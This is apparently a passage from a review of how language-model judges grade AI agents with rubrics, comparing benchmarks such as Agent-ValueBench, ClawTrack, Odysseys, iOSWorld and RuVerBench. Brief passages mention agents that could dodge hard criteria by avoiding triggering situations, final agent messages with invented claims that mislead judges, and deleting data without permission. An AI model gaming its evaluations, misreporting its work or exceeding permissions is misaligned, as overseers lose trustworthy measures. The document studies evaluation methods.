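| Not applicable | 4 ÷ 6 = 67% | (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33 |
| Met | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.60 |
| Not met | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | (4 − 6) ÷ 10 = −0.20 |

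Counting the untriggered criteria as met raises the agent's share by 13 percentage points. It would add nothing for an agent that met all of the other six, and 40 points for an agent that met none. Weak agents therefore gain most, and the differences between agents shrink. The denominator also affects the score. If the judge gave the four untriggered criteria 0 but the program still divided by ten, DRACO's score would fall from 0.33 to 0.20.

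OctoBench also excludes conditional criteria that no event triggered. This affects only its average, because a run can still meet every criterion whether the program excludes the untriggered ones or counts them as met.

How much the rule matters depends on the rubric. Gandhi and colleagues compared criteria written for individual tasks with a fixed set of 21 used across 90 different tasks. The judge marked 10.7% of verdicts on the fixed set as not applicable, compared with 1.9% on the task-specific criteria. One fixed criterion, about handling times correctly, did not apply to 67.6% of the runs. Counting these verdicts as passes would still have raised the overall pass rate by only about half a percentage point with either kind of rubric, because the agents rarely failed the fixed criteria and the task-specific ones nearly always applied. The distortion would be much larger for a rubric with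 many rules about rare emergencies.

Writers should also distinguish a conditional criterion from a prohibition. An agent that contacts no suppliers has met the criterion "The agent does not contact suppliers without permission", because it could have broken that rule at any time. But its run doesn't show whether it would meet "When the agent contacts a supplier, it says who approved the message". DRACO's prompt makes a similar distinction, in which a criterion about how well an agent recovers from errors doesn't apply to a run without errors, but a criterion about avoiding errors does.

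If untriggered criteria are left out of the score, an agent can escape a difficult criterion by avoiding the situation that triggers it. Ding and colleagues mention such strategies as a problem for future work. DRACO's prompt reduces this risk by requiring the judge to choose "fail" when it is unsure whether a criterion applies. A rubric can also include an unconditional criterion for any step the task requires. For example, if the manager had asked the agent to get a written answer from the rival, an agent that never wrote to the rival should fail that step.

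### Agent-ValueBench: which value an agent acts on

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) tests which of two conflicting values an agent favours, a choice it can face even when it obeys every rule. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks and takes its 332 values from psychological questionnaires and theories. Its simulated workplaces draw on six earlier collections of agent tasks, including AgentHarm. The tasks never name the conflict, so the agent shows its preference only through what it does.

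For each task, a model wrote two reference runs, one for each value, and marked the observable actions that distinguish them. Psychologists reviewed both runs. A model turned the marked actions into criteria for the task, following the team's general instructions for making a rubric. Psychologists then read every rubric. They accepted 3,962 unchanged, repaired 327 and rewrote 46.

The team froze the rubrics before checking how well a judge applied them. Otherwise, it might have unintentionally adjusted the criteria until the judge's results looked right.

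Each criterion has a question, a weight and a description of the behaviour that earns 2, 1 or 0 points. Suppose an agent in a school office has to prepare a parent volunteer for a class trip. Concern for the children favours sharing their medical details, and privacy favours holding them back. The criteria for privacy might be:

| Question | Weight | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | This run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
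| How much medical information does the agent send? | 2 | Only details about the volunteer's own group | The whole list with some details removed | The whole list unchanged | 1 |
| Does the agent check who may see the records? | 1 | Before sending them | After sending them | Never | 2 |

The score for a value is again the weighted share of the available points, here (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) ÷ (2 × 3) = 0.67. If the judge gave full credit for removing only some details, the score would rise to 1. A separate set of criteria covers concern for the children. An agent can do well on both values, for example by giving the volunteer everything about the group and nothing about anyone else. The rubric doesn't define either value as the right one, so a low score describes how the agent behaved but doesn't mean it behaved badly.

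Dong and colleagues' rules let the judge match only observable behaviour to these descriptions. That behaviour can include what the agent looked up and how it interpreted what it found, as long as the trajectory shows it. The judge therefore doesn't have to guess at motives, but an agent that sent one group's details because it had overlooked the rest of the file would earn the same 2 points as one that deliberately protected the other children.

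To test the judge, psychologists scored 100 runs with the same frozen rubrics. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the judge's, and in 92% of cases the psychologists and the judge agreed on whether the agent favoured one value, favoured the other or came close to a tie. A judge that often gave 2 points for behaviour worth 1 could still get results this good, just as GPT-4's overly generous marks in *ARB* still correlated well with people's. Detecting this requires comparing the points criterion by criterion.

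In a separate test, six psychologists read 240 of the reference runs without knowing which value each was meant to show, and the majority chose correctly for 95%. This supports the claim that the two values lead to recognisably different behaviour, but it doesn't show that an agent would behave the same way outside these tasks. When the team ran GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold instead of a simple loop, its score for discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 to 8.48 out of 10. A score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, and a developer who changes the scaffold should measure again.

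### ClawTrack: scoring each turn

OctoBench and Agent-ValueBench judge conduct over the whole run. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, instead score every turn, meaning one step in which the agent thinks, acts and receives a reply. The benchmark appeared in July 2026 and has 320 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and law. The judge rates each turn from 0 to 1 on four qualities: whether it serves the goal, how efficient it is, how well it uses the available information, and whether the agent checks its results. These ratings give one score for the turn:

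turn score = goal × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × information + 0.2 × checking)

Because the goal rating multiplies everything else, an efficient step in the wrong direction earns little. The run's process score is the average over its turns. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university experiment and calculate the volume of a fish bag:

| Turn | Goal | Efficiency | Information | Checking | Turn score |
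|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the experiment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.860 |
| 2. Opens a relevant page | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.630 |
| 3. Opens an irrelevant page | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.066 |
| 4. Opens the correct source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 5. Compares other sources | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.738 |
| 6. Gives the answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.940 |

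The answer was correct, so a test of the result alone would give full marks. The process score was 0.662, and it would have been 0.781 without the third turn. This difference is useful for diagnosis, although few users would care about one wasted page.

The checking column has the same problem as an untriggered criterion. Wu and colleagues explain that checking scores 0.5 by default before the final turn, and that early turns often have nothing to check. This default lowers the score of a good turn and raises that of a bad one. If the first five turns left out checking and split its weight equally between efficiency and information, the process score would be 0.705. Wu and colleagues conclude that checking results is the main weakness of current agents. The default may explain part of this finding, since it keeps the average checking score close to 0.5 in any long run.

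Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted rubrics for the other 280 using these as examples, and people reviewed the drafts. A full rubric describes five levels of performance for each quality in terms specific to the task. Three people then scored 50 turns, and the judge, also Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with their average scores at a kappa of 0.851. The people agreed with each other at 0.874. The judge's agreement with them was highest for the goal (0.872) and lowest for checking (0.829), where people may differ over how much checking is enough. The sample is small and came from only 25 tasks.

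Claude Opus 4.8 was also tested, and it had the highest average process score of the 20 models tested on the tasks without images or video. Wu and colleagues regraded the same runs with three other judges and found an average correlation of 0.81 between judges. This makes it unlikely that the scores depend mainly on the choice of judge, but a judge could still slightly favour its own runs without lowering the correlation much.

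Averaging over turns also hides rare but serious misconduct. If misconduct drops one turn's score from 0.8 to 0, the process score falls by 0.13 in a six-turn run but by only 0.03 in a thirty-turn run. ClawTrack therefore handles safety separately. A severe violation, such as deleting data without permission, reduces the task score to zero and fails the run, regardless of the other turns.

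## Odysseys: rubric grading compared with one verdict on the whole run

Writing rubrics takes a lot of work, so it matters whether they identify successful runs better than a judge asked only whether the agent did its job. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) graded the same runs both ways and compared the results with human labels. Their benchmark has 200 long web-browsing tasks on live sites and 1,225 yes-or-no criteria, about six per task.

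Odysseys builds its tasks from 2,380 browsing sessions, which 248 recruits labelled from their own histories. GPT-5.4 then joined related sessions into longer tasks. One task is to find a Brussels sprouts recipe with Parmesan and balsamic vinegar, check whether a 5.5-quart pot comes in light green, and find a video about installing a dishwasher, leaving all three pages open. A harder one is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums. Requests average 272 words, and the agent has up to 100 steps.

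GPT-5.4 drafted most of the criteria in Odysseys while creating the tasks. It composed 90 tasks from several sessions each and made another 80 by expanding single sessions. The authors contributed the other 30 tasks. One author checked every criterion, and a model with web search compared the criteria with the live sites. The results therefore apply to rubrics that people have checked, which may differ from rubrics that experts write.

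For the 80 expanded tasks, GPT-5.4's instructions required every criterion to trace back to something in the request. ResearchRubrics, by contrast, deliberately included requirements that the user never stated. An overall judge on these Odysseys tasks can find every requirement in the request, so any advantage the rubric has probably doesn't come from expert knowledge.

### How the two judges work

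The rubric judge is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. Each call gives it the request, one criterion with a note on how to verify it, the full list of actions and every screenshot in order. It must judge only that criterion. A filter on a shopping site counts only if the results visibly change. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81 steps per run, and the screenshots are sent again for each criterion, so grading one run means sending roughly 500 screenshots.

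Some criteria still contain several requirements. One criterion for the kitchen task covers both ingredients and the recipe's title, oven temperature and cooking time. Another, for the baseball trip, requires an official game date for all 30 stadiums, so an itinerary with dates for only 29 gets no credit for that criterion.

The overall judge, WebJudge, comes from Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, who built it for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 shorter web tasks. It works in three steps:

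1. It reads the request and lists the key points that a successful run must satisfy.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It reads the request, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns "success" or "failure".

WebJudge generates its own small rubric and applies all the criteria at once. It doesn't use the agent's final message, because Xue and colleagues found that these messages often contained invented claims that misled judges.

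On its own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge with OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with people on 85.7% of runs by six agents. *StructAgent* (2026) reports that a similar judge, which its developers later built with a different model, agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, or 86%. Both results came from shorter tasks. A person could complete about three quarters of the Online-Mind2Web tasks in ten steps or fewer.

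### The comparison with human labels

Jang and colleagues had annotators step through 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and mark each criterion as met or unmet. The rubric judge agreed with the annotators on individual criteria with a kappa of 0.788. When a run counted as a success only if it met every criterion, kappa was 0.849, compared with 0.508 for WebJudge.

The paper gives rates instead of counts, but the rates for whole runs fit 121 runs and imply these numbers:

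| | WebJudge | All criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, according to people | 69 | 66 |
| Successful runs that the judge passed | 48 | 64 |
| Successful runs that the judge failed | 21 | 2 |
| Unsuccessful runs that the judge passed | 9 | 7 |
| Unsuccessful runs that the judge failed | 43 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 92.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.508 | 0.849 |

WebJudge made 30 errors and rubric grading made 9, a difference too large to be due to chance. Nearly all of the difference comes from successful runs that WebJudge marked as failures. The two methods passed almost the same number of unsuccessful runs. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, judges without a list of checks made the opposite error and passed most of the incomplete reports.

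The judge was about as accurate on single criteria (92.3%) as on whole runs (92.6%), although its kappa was higher for whole runs. The reported rates imply that people marked about 75% of the criteria as met but only 55% of the runs as successful, and a more even split raises kappa at similar accuracy. The rates also imply that the judge recognised 96% of the met criteria but only about 81% of the unmet ones.

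The judge passed 64 of the 66 runs that met every criterion, or 97%. If it had an independent 4% chance of wrongly failing each met criterion, such a run with six criteria would pass only about 78% of the time. The wrong rejections must have been concentrated in runs that missed another criterion anyway. Requiring every criterion was therefore safer here than you would expect from the similar calculations for APEX-Agents and BankerToolBench.

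### Which labels, and how many?

It isn't clear what human verdict WebJudge was compared with. Jang and colleagues describe annotators marking criteria, but not judging the whole run separately. They could have derived a verdict by counting a run as successful if the annotator marked every criterion as met. But the figures imply 69 successes in WebJudge's comparison and 66 in the rubric's, so the two comparisons can't have used exactly the same labels. That three-run difference is too small to explain the difference in accuracy.

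The reported number of labelled criteria also seems too high. Jang and colleagues say they measured agreement over all 1,225 criteria in the benchmark, but 120 runs with about six criteria each would give about 730. Even if the annotators had chosen the tasks with the longest rubrics, they would have labelled at most 985 criteria, because the other 80 tasks have at least three each. Unless the sample included several runs of the same task, 1,225 is probably a mistake. The kappa of 0.788 may still be correct, but it would be based on fewer labels.

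Labels collected by criterion could also favour the rubric, because they miss any failure the criteria don't cover. One Odysseys request has only four criteria. It asks for a green evening dress that ships within the United States, matching shoes in size 9.5, the name and price of both, a printing firm's minimum order and delivery times, a summary, and both product pages left open. Suppose the agent does everything else but closes the dress page, and none of the four criteria covers that page staying open. The annotator and the rubric judge both mark all four as met. If an overall judge fails the run because of the closed page, the comparison counts its verdict as an error, although the user might well agree with it.

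Some of WebJudge's 21 wrong rejections may be cases like this. The same problem affected *PrismaCoder*, where people and models rated code with the same rubric. To avoid it, researchers could ask people for an overall verdict before showing them any criteria, then check both judges against that verdict.

### Other differences between the judges

The two methods differ in much more than the number of questions:

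| | Rubric judge | WebJudge, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | About six criteria that an author has checked | Key points that the judge lists itself |
| Help with checking | A note on how to verify each criterion | None |
| Screenshots | All | Only those it rates as relevant |
| Agent's final message | Only if the list of actions includes it | Left out |
| Verdicts per run | About six | One |

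The missing screenshots could explain many of the wrong rejections. An Odysseys run may visit a dozen pages for several unrelated purposes, and if WebJudge discards the screenshot that shows a price, it has no evidence that the agent found that price. Xue and colleagues found that WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even for runs of 80 steps, so length alone is probably not the cause.

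Jang and colleagues say Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the judge in all their experiments, so both methods presumably used it. But the same model may suit one method better than the other. In the original tests, WebJudge with o4-mini gave all six agents lower success rates than people did, while WebJudge with GPT-4o gave them higher rates. WebJudge's strictness in Odysseys may therefore come partly from the model.

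Across the full benchmark, WebJudge was stricter than the rubric on Opus 4.6 but more lenient on the much weaker Qwen-3.5-9B. It passed 37.0% of Opus 4.6's runs, while 44.5% met every rubric criterion. For Qwen-3.5-9B, it passed 18.0%, while 13.5% met every criterion. WebJudge also ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 above GPT-5.4, while the rubric ranked GPT-5.4 higher. Humans labelled only Opus 4.6's runs, so their labels can't show which method was right about the other agents.

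In this set-up, the rubric judge was much better than WebJudge at predicting whether people would mark every criterion as met. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the advantage came from checked criteria, separate calls or extra screenshots. Researchers could find out by giving one model the same screenshots in every condition and varying only whether it sees the criteria and how many it judges per call.

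Partial credit is useful whichever judge is more accurate. On the 109 hardest tasks, Opus 4.6 met every criterion 11.0% of the time but met 53.2% of the criteria on average. A single pass-or-fail verdict would not show this partial progress. Much of the shortfall came from the step limit, and doubling it to 200 raised the agent's complete successes across all tasks from 44.5% to 76.5%.

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) use the same judge in *MYPCBENCH* to score 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer, and cite the Odysseys comparison as evidence that it is reliable. They added a rule that a criterion fails if a later step undoes the work that met it. Without that rule, a judge might pass an agent that put the right item in a shopping basket and then removed it.

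### WebGym: the same judges with and without criteria

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the criteria alone. WebGym is a collection of nearly 300,000 web tasks for training agents, and GPT-4o wrote the criteria for all of them. Three models each judged 80 human-labelled runs twice, once with the criteria and once with only the task description.

The criteria improved accuracy and precision for all three models, but recall fell slightly for Qwen3-VL-8B and more for GPT-4o. Those two models made fewer wrong passes but more wrong rejections. In Odysseys, by contrast, the rubric method's main advantage over WebJudge was far fewer wrong rejections.

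Checking the criteria may explain part of this difference. Bai and colleagues attribute the wrong rejections to overly strict criteria, which they consider almost unavoidable when a model writes the rubric. In Odysseys, an author could correct such criteria. The WebGym team accepted the lower recall because wrong passes do more harm when the verdicts are used to train an agent.

The test is small, and the team chose the runs so that its own rubric judge had passed about half of them at each level of difficulty. Error rates on ordinary runs could therefore differ. If the annotators saw the criteria before judging the runs, their labels would also favour the rubric, as the labels in Odysseys may have.

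WebGym also uses its criteria to create new tasks. One task is to find an upcoming piano concert by a winner of the Chopin Competition. It has nine required facts in three groups, including details of the pianist and details of the concert. GPT-4o can leave out one or two groups to make five easier tasks that already have criteria.

### iOSWorld: judging the whole run or single steps

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) includes the labels that Odysseys lacks. Its benchmark has 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, with an average of 8.4 criteria each. A coding agent drafted the criteria and people corrected them. Four annotators divided up 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. For each run, they marked every criterion and separately judged whether the agent had succeeded.

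Odysseys compares two judges. The full-run judge receives every screenshot and action, the agent's final answer and all the criteria in one call. It returns a verdict on the whole run and one on each criterion. The single-step judge looks at one screenshot at a time and lists the criteria that the agent has now met. A criterion counts as met if any step satisfies it.

| Agreement with people | Full-run judge | Single-step judge |
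|---|---|---|
| Overall success, kappa | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Single criteria, kappa | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Unmet criteria that the judge passed | 79 | 188 |

Splitting the run into steps made the judge pass too many criteria. It marked an average of 83% of each run's criteria as met, while people marked 70%. One screenshot may seem to satisfy a criterion even though later ones show that the agent didn't finish the job. Each extra step also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake that the scoring rule never corrects.

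The full-run judge's kappa of 0.77 shows that a model given the criteria can match people's overall verdicts fairly well. The study didn't test a judge without the criteria, so it is unclear how much they helped. The judge's pass rate stayed within about two percentage points of the share of runs that met every criterion. But the judge gave its overall verdict and then its verdict on each criterion in the same answer, so they may have influenced each other.

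The choice of model mattered almost as much as the choice of method had in Odysseys. When the team regraded the same runs with five other models, kappa ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, a spread of 0.28, compared with a difference of 0.34 between the two methods in Odysseys. GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa, although it is the larger version of the team's usual judge, GPT-5.4 Mini. It failed 27 runs that people had passed and passed only one that people had failed.

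Agreement also varied with the agent. The usual judge's kappa for overall success was 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash. These samples are small, and the new labels, unlike the original ones, were made without calibration among annotators. Still, the results suggest that Odysseys' high agreement on Opus 4.6's runs may not hold for every agent.

### RAND: one call or many?

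Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked how a judge should apply a rubric once it has one. They tested five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the whole rubric in one call and returns one score.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each required item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
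- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits a general rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program sets their weights.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the judge uses it.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software called DSPy repeatedly adjusts the judge's instructions to reduce its errors on model-written examples.

They compared the scores with human graders' scores on four kinds of material: school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to specialist biology questions, and 70 runs in which agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the scoring scale, so 0.10 means the judge was off by a tenth of the scale on average. "Split" means criteria decomposition in the first two rows and the list of items in the others.

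| Material | GPT-4.1, single | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4o mini, single | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Agent runs | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

Splitting the criteria across separate prompts usually made the scores less accurate. On the agent runs, it increased the error for all five models tested, though some of the increases are small enough to be chance. On the biology answers, it helped the three smaller models, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, while larger ones handle them well. This finding is tentative because there were only 48 biology answers.

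Metaprompting and prompt optimisation didn't reliably help either. Rewriting the rubric for harmful requests raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436. ResearchRubrics reported similar damage when a model expanded the criteria.

RAND's results contradict Odysseys less directly than they seem to, because the single-rubric judge also had a rubric. The study therefore offers little evidence about judging without one. It is evidence against splitting a rubric automatically, but the splitting had its own problems. For essays and harmful requests, a program chose the weights by fitting them to model-written answers, which may not have resembled the real ones. The team also used older models and left out those that reason at length before answering.

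The human labels may have affected these results too, but in the opposite direction from Odysseys. Essay graders gave each essay one mark from 1 to 6, and three people each judged the whole response to a harmful request. A sum of separate criteria can easily differ from a verdict that people reached without adding up parts. The biology questions, which came with lists of required items, were the only material on which item-by-item grading helped some models. A judge may agree best with people when it grades the way they did, so researchers should choose labels that reflect what they want to measure before comparing methods.

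### The case for overall verdicts

In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional work, human experts compare whole deliverables and choose the better one, without adding up points for separate criteria. Clients and managers do much the same when deciding whose work to use.

An expert judging the whole deliverable can notice faults that the rubric writer did not foresee. In the consulting study by Asthana and colleagues, experts' broader ratings ruled out about half of the responses that had passed enough of the specific checks. An overall verdict can also reflect how faults combine. A wrong assumption early in a report can make ten correct calculations useless, but a weighted sum still gives credit for all ten unless the rubric has a rule for such cases.

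Comparisons between deliverables are also easier to interpret. If experts prefer an agent's work to a professional's half the time, most readers will understand roughly how good it is. A rubric score of 60% is harder to interpret because it depends on how demanding the rubric's writers were. Comparisons also save the work of writing a rubric, but this saving shrinks as developers test more agents, because experts must read every new set of deliverables, while a model can cheaply reuse a finished rubric.

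Experts who give overall verdicts can also overlook essential faults and disagree about whole files, as BankerToolBench's bankers did. A developer can't tell from a preference alone what to fix, so the experts would have to explain their choices.

GDPval's approach relies on experts who know what good work looks like, so it is weak evidence for replacing them with a cheap model that gives one verdict. WebJudge rejected 21 of the 69 runs that people considered successful, and in iOSWorld even a judge with the full rubric could be far too strict with the wrong model. Developers who want to automate overall verdicts should first compare their judge's verdicts with those of experts who judged the whole work without seeing a rubric.

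## RuVerBench: testing whether judges apply criteria correctly

Most of the projects described so far tested a judge on their own tasks, which makes it hard to compare the judges' accuracy. In June 2026, Peng and colleagues released *RuVerBench*, which tests 18 models on the same outputs and criteria. PaperBench's JudgeEval had done this for replications of five papers, but RuVerBench covers a much wider range of tasks.

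The test set has 2,458 pairs, each with one output and one criterion. In 1,615 pairs, the output is a research report averaging about 7,000 tokens. In the other 843, it is a coding agent's trajectory averaging about 49,000 tokens. The criteria come from ResearchRubrics, OctoBench and two other research benchmarks, after the team removed about 6% as unclear or impossible to check. The judge reads one pair at a time and decides whether the output meets the criterion.

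Two groups of people independently labelled every pair, following nine written rules. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs (kappa 0.808), and the team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The whole process took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per pair.

According to the final labels, 39% of the report criteria were met, compared with 83% of the coding criteria. Because of this imbalance, Peng and colleagues use balanced accuracy. For each kind of output, they calculate it separately for four categories of criteria and average the results.

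### How well the judges did

| Judge | Reports | Weakest category | Coding runs | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | numbers, facts (93.8) | 86.5 | planning (83.7) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | numbers (90.4) | 84.3 | planning (81.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | facts (90.3) | 85.0 | tools (81.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | logic (86.4) | 89.4 | requested task (86.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | numbers (85.0) | 83.0 | tools (72.1) |
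| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | logic (83.9) | 71.6 | rules (66.8) |
| People, average of both groups | 94.5 | | 90.5 | |

The best judges came close to the human average, but no model was best at both kinds of output. Small models did reasonably well on reports but much worse on coding runs, where the evidence may be spread over dozens of steps.

The human average combines two groups with very different scores. On the coding runs, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the team's internal group scored 86.2, with GPT-5.4 in between. The comparison also favours the humans because the team rechecked only the pairs on which the groups disagreed, so neither group could lose points for a mistake they both made.

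Across all 18 models, the hardest report criteria concerned logic and facts, which a judge can't check by looking for a heading or a number. The hardest coding criteria concerned tool use and compliance with rules, which require a judge to compare what the agent did with instructions that may appear tens of thousands of tokens earlier. But the table shows that models differ in their weak points, so a developer whose rubric is mostly about tools should look at the tool-use scores instead of the overall score.

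The category scores for coding runs are less certain than they look. Only about 92 of the coding criteria concern tools. If unmet criteria are as common among these as in the rest of the coding set, about 16 are unmet, and one more mistake on those 16 lowers the category's score by about three points.

The team ran these judges in April and May 2026. Newer models have appeared since, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Some are probably better judges, but newer models aren't always better. When Gandalf's developers tried the newer GPT-6.1-Sol, it wrongly rejected more than twice as many criteria as the older Gemini 3 Flash.

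### Partial evidence and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues read the strongest models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as complete. One criterion required a table row on a particular study to give its title, a statistical test and a finding on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Another criterion required all the information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the report because its stated time frame was right, but missed older evidence in it.

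In the second kind of mistake, the judge adds a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain. One report described a filter that stops a coding assistant from reproducing public code. Claude Opus 4.7 failed the report because it never called the filter a "necessary mitigation measure", although the criterion didn't require those words. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory, or failed an agent under a rule whose condition was never met.

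Some mistakes fit neither description. One criterion required the agent to address the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that wrote in English because the user had written in English. The judge applied a sensible general habit instead of the written rule. Another criterion required the agent to read a file before editing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed an agent that edited a file it had just created, presumably because the agent already knew what the file contained, but the gold label was "not met". Many programmers would agree with the judge, so whether this counts as a mistake depends on how literally people read the rule.

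The judges also had less guidance than the human annotators. Under the annotators' rules, for example, a plan to do something doesn't count as doing it, and the absence of a visible violation doesn't prove compliance. The judges' prompts, which came from the original benchmarks, were shorter and left out both rules. Some of the errors may therefore come from missing instructions rather than poor judgement.

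### Do the best judges make the same mistakes?

Three top judges made mostly different mistakes, so replacing one with another can change which criteria are misjudged. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and found that the overlap averaged only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding runs. They conclude that errors depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion.

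If this overlap is the number of mistakes two judges share divided by the number that at least one of them makes, two judges with 100 mistakes each on the reports would share about 28. They would share only about 6 if their mistakes were unrelated (100 × 100 ÷ 1,615). So some criteria are hard for every judge, even though most mistakes are made by only one judge.

This suggests that a panel of different judges could make fewer mistakes than a single judge. If three judges made 100 mistakes each and every pair shared 28, a majority vote would be wrong in 28 cases if all three shared the same 28 mistakes, and in up to 84 if they did not. Peng and colleagues did not test such a panel.

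*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined Jev, a model that picks from a list of permitted answers without explaining its choice. On criteria with rating scales, three ordinary language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on its most confident mistakes. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 50%. No panel of judges in the study was clearly better than the best single judge.

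The two findings can both be true. The Jev study selected the mistakes Jev was surest of. It also used short texts and rating scales, where human raters may have relied on unwritten conventions that a vote among judges can't supply. RuVerBench's yes-or-no criteria leave less room for such conventions.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that a panel can also be less accurate than its best judge. When they combined Gemini 3 Flash with two weaker models to grade chatbot conversations, the panel chose the right label 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone. A majority vote is likely to help only when the judges are of similar quality.

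### Strict and lenient prompts

A developer who finds a judge too generous can tell it to be stricter. Peng and colleagues tested a strict and a lenient prompt with six models on a fifth of the test set. In the strict prompt, they told the judge to answer "yes" only if the output met the criterion explicitly and completely. In the lenient prompt, they told it to accept different wording with the same meaning. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, compared with the normal prompt. Models are listed from best to worst by their scores on coding runs.

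| Judge | Reports, lenient | Reports, strict | Coding runs, lenient | Coding runs, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The two weakest models did change the most on coding runs, but Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points under the strict prompt.

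A likely explanation is that a strict prompt makes a judge fail outputs more often without helping it understand them. This improves a judge that accepts too much and harms one that is already strict. A model's strictness also varies with the material. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs but lenient on reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. Developers should therefore count a judge's wrong passes and wrong failures on their own material before changing its prompt.

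The results for coding runs are also imprecise. A fifth of that set is about 169 criteria, of which 18 concern planning. At the usual rate, only three of those 18 would be unmet. Because the score is an average over categories, a judge that judges one more of those three correctly raises its overall score by about four points. A change of 11.8 points could therefore come from a few verdicts.

### Several criteria in one call

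To save money, developers often put several criteria in one call. Peng and colleagues found that this did little harm for reports. With four criteria per call, the six judges' scores changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points.

On coding runs, GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per call, 19.3 with three and 35.4 with five. Every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. Peng and colleagues suggest this happens because the judge has to make several decisions over the same long trajectory, where the evidence for each is scattered.

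Divided attention may not explain all of this. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full coding set, so a 35-point drop would put it below the 50 expected from coin tosses. When the scoring program couldn't read a judge's answer, it assigned a random verdict, so one badly formatted answer to a call with five criteria would produce five random verdicts. The subset's small size also adds uncertainty, since its 169 criteria fill at most 33 calls of five.

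Other judges have handled many criteria at once without such losses. Gandalf, for example, did at least as well with 16 criteria per session as with 4. It can reopen a file or run a new check for each criterion, whereas a RuVerBench judge has to assess every criterion from a single reading.

The study of Jev also included a larger comparison on short texts, such as learners' essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) graded 1,021 texts twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one call. The rubrics averaged about five criteria.

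Three judges on nine sets of texts give 27 comparisons. In 16 of them, the two methods were equally accurate to within five points. Seven were inconclusive. The other four showed a clear difference, but in opposite directions:

| Judge | Texts | Effect of using one call |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Learners' essays | +6.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Learners' essays | +5.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Answers to general questions | −5.3 points |
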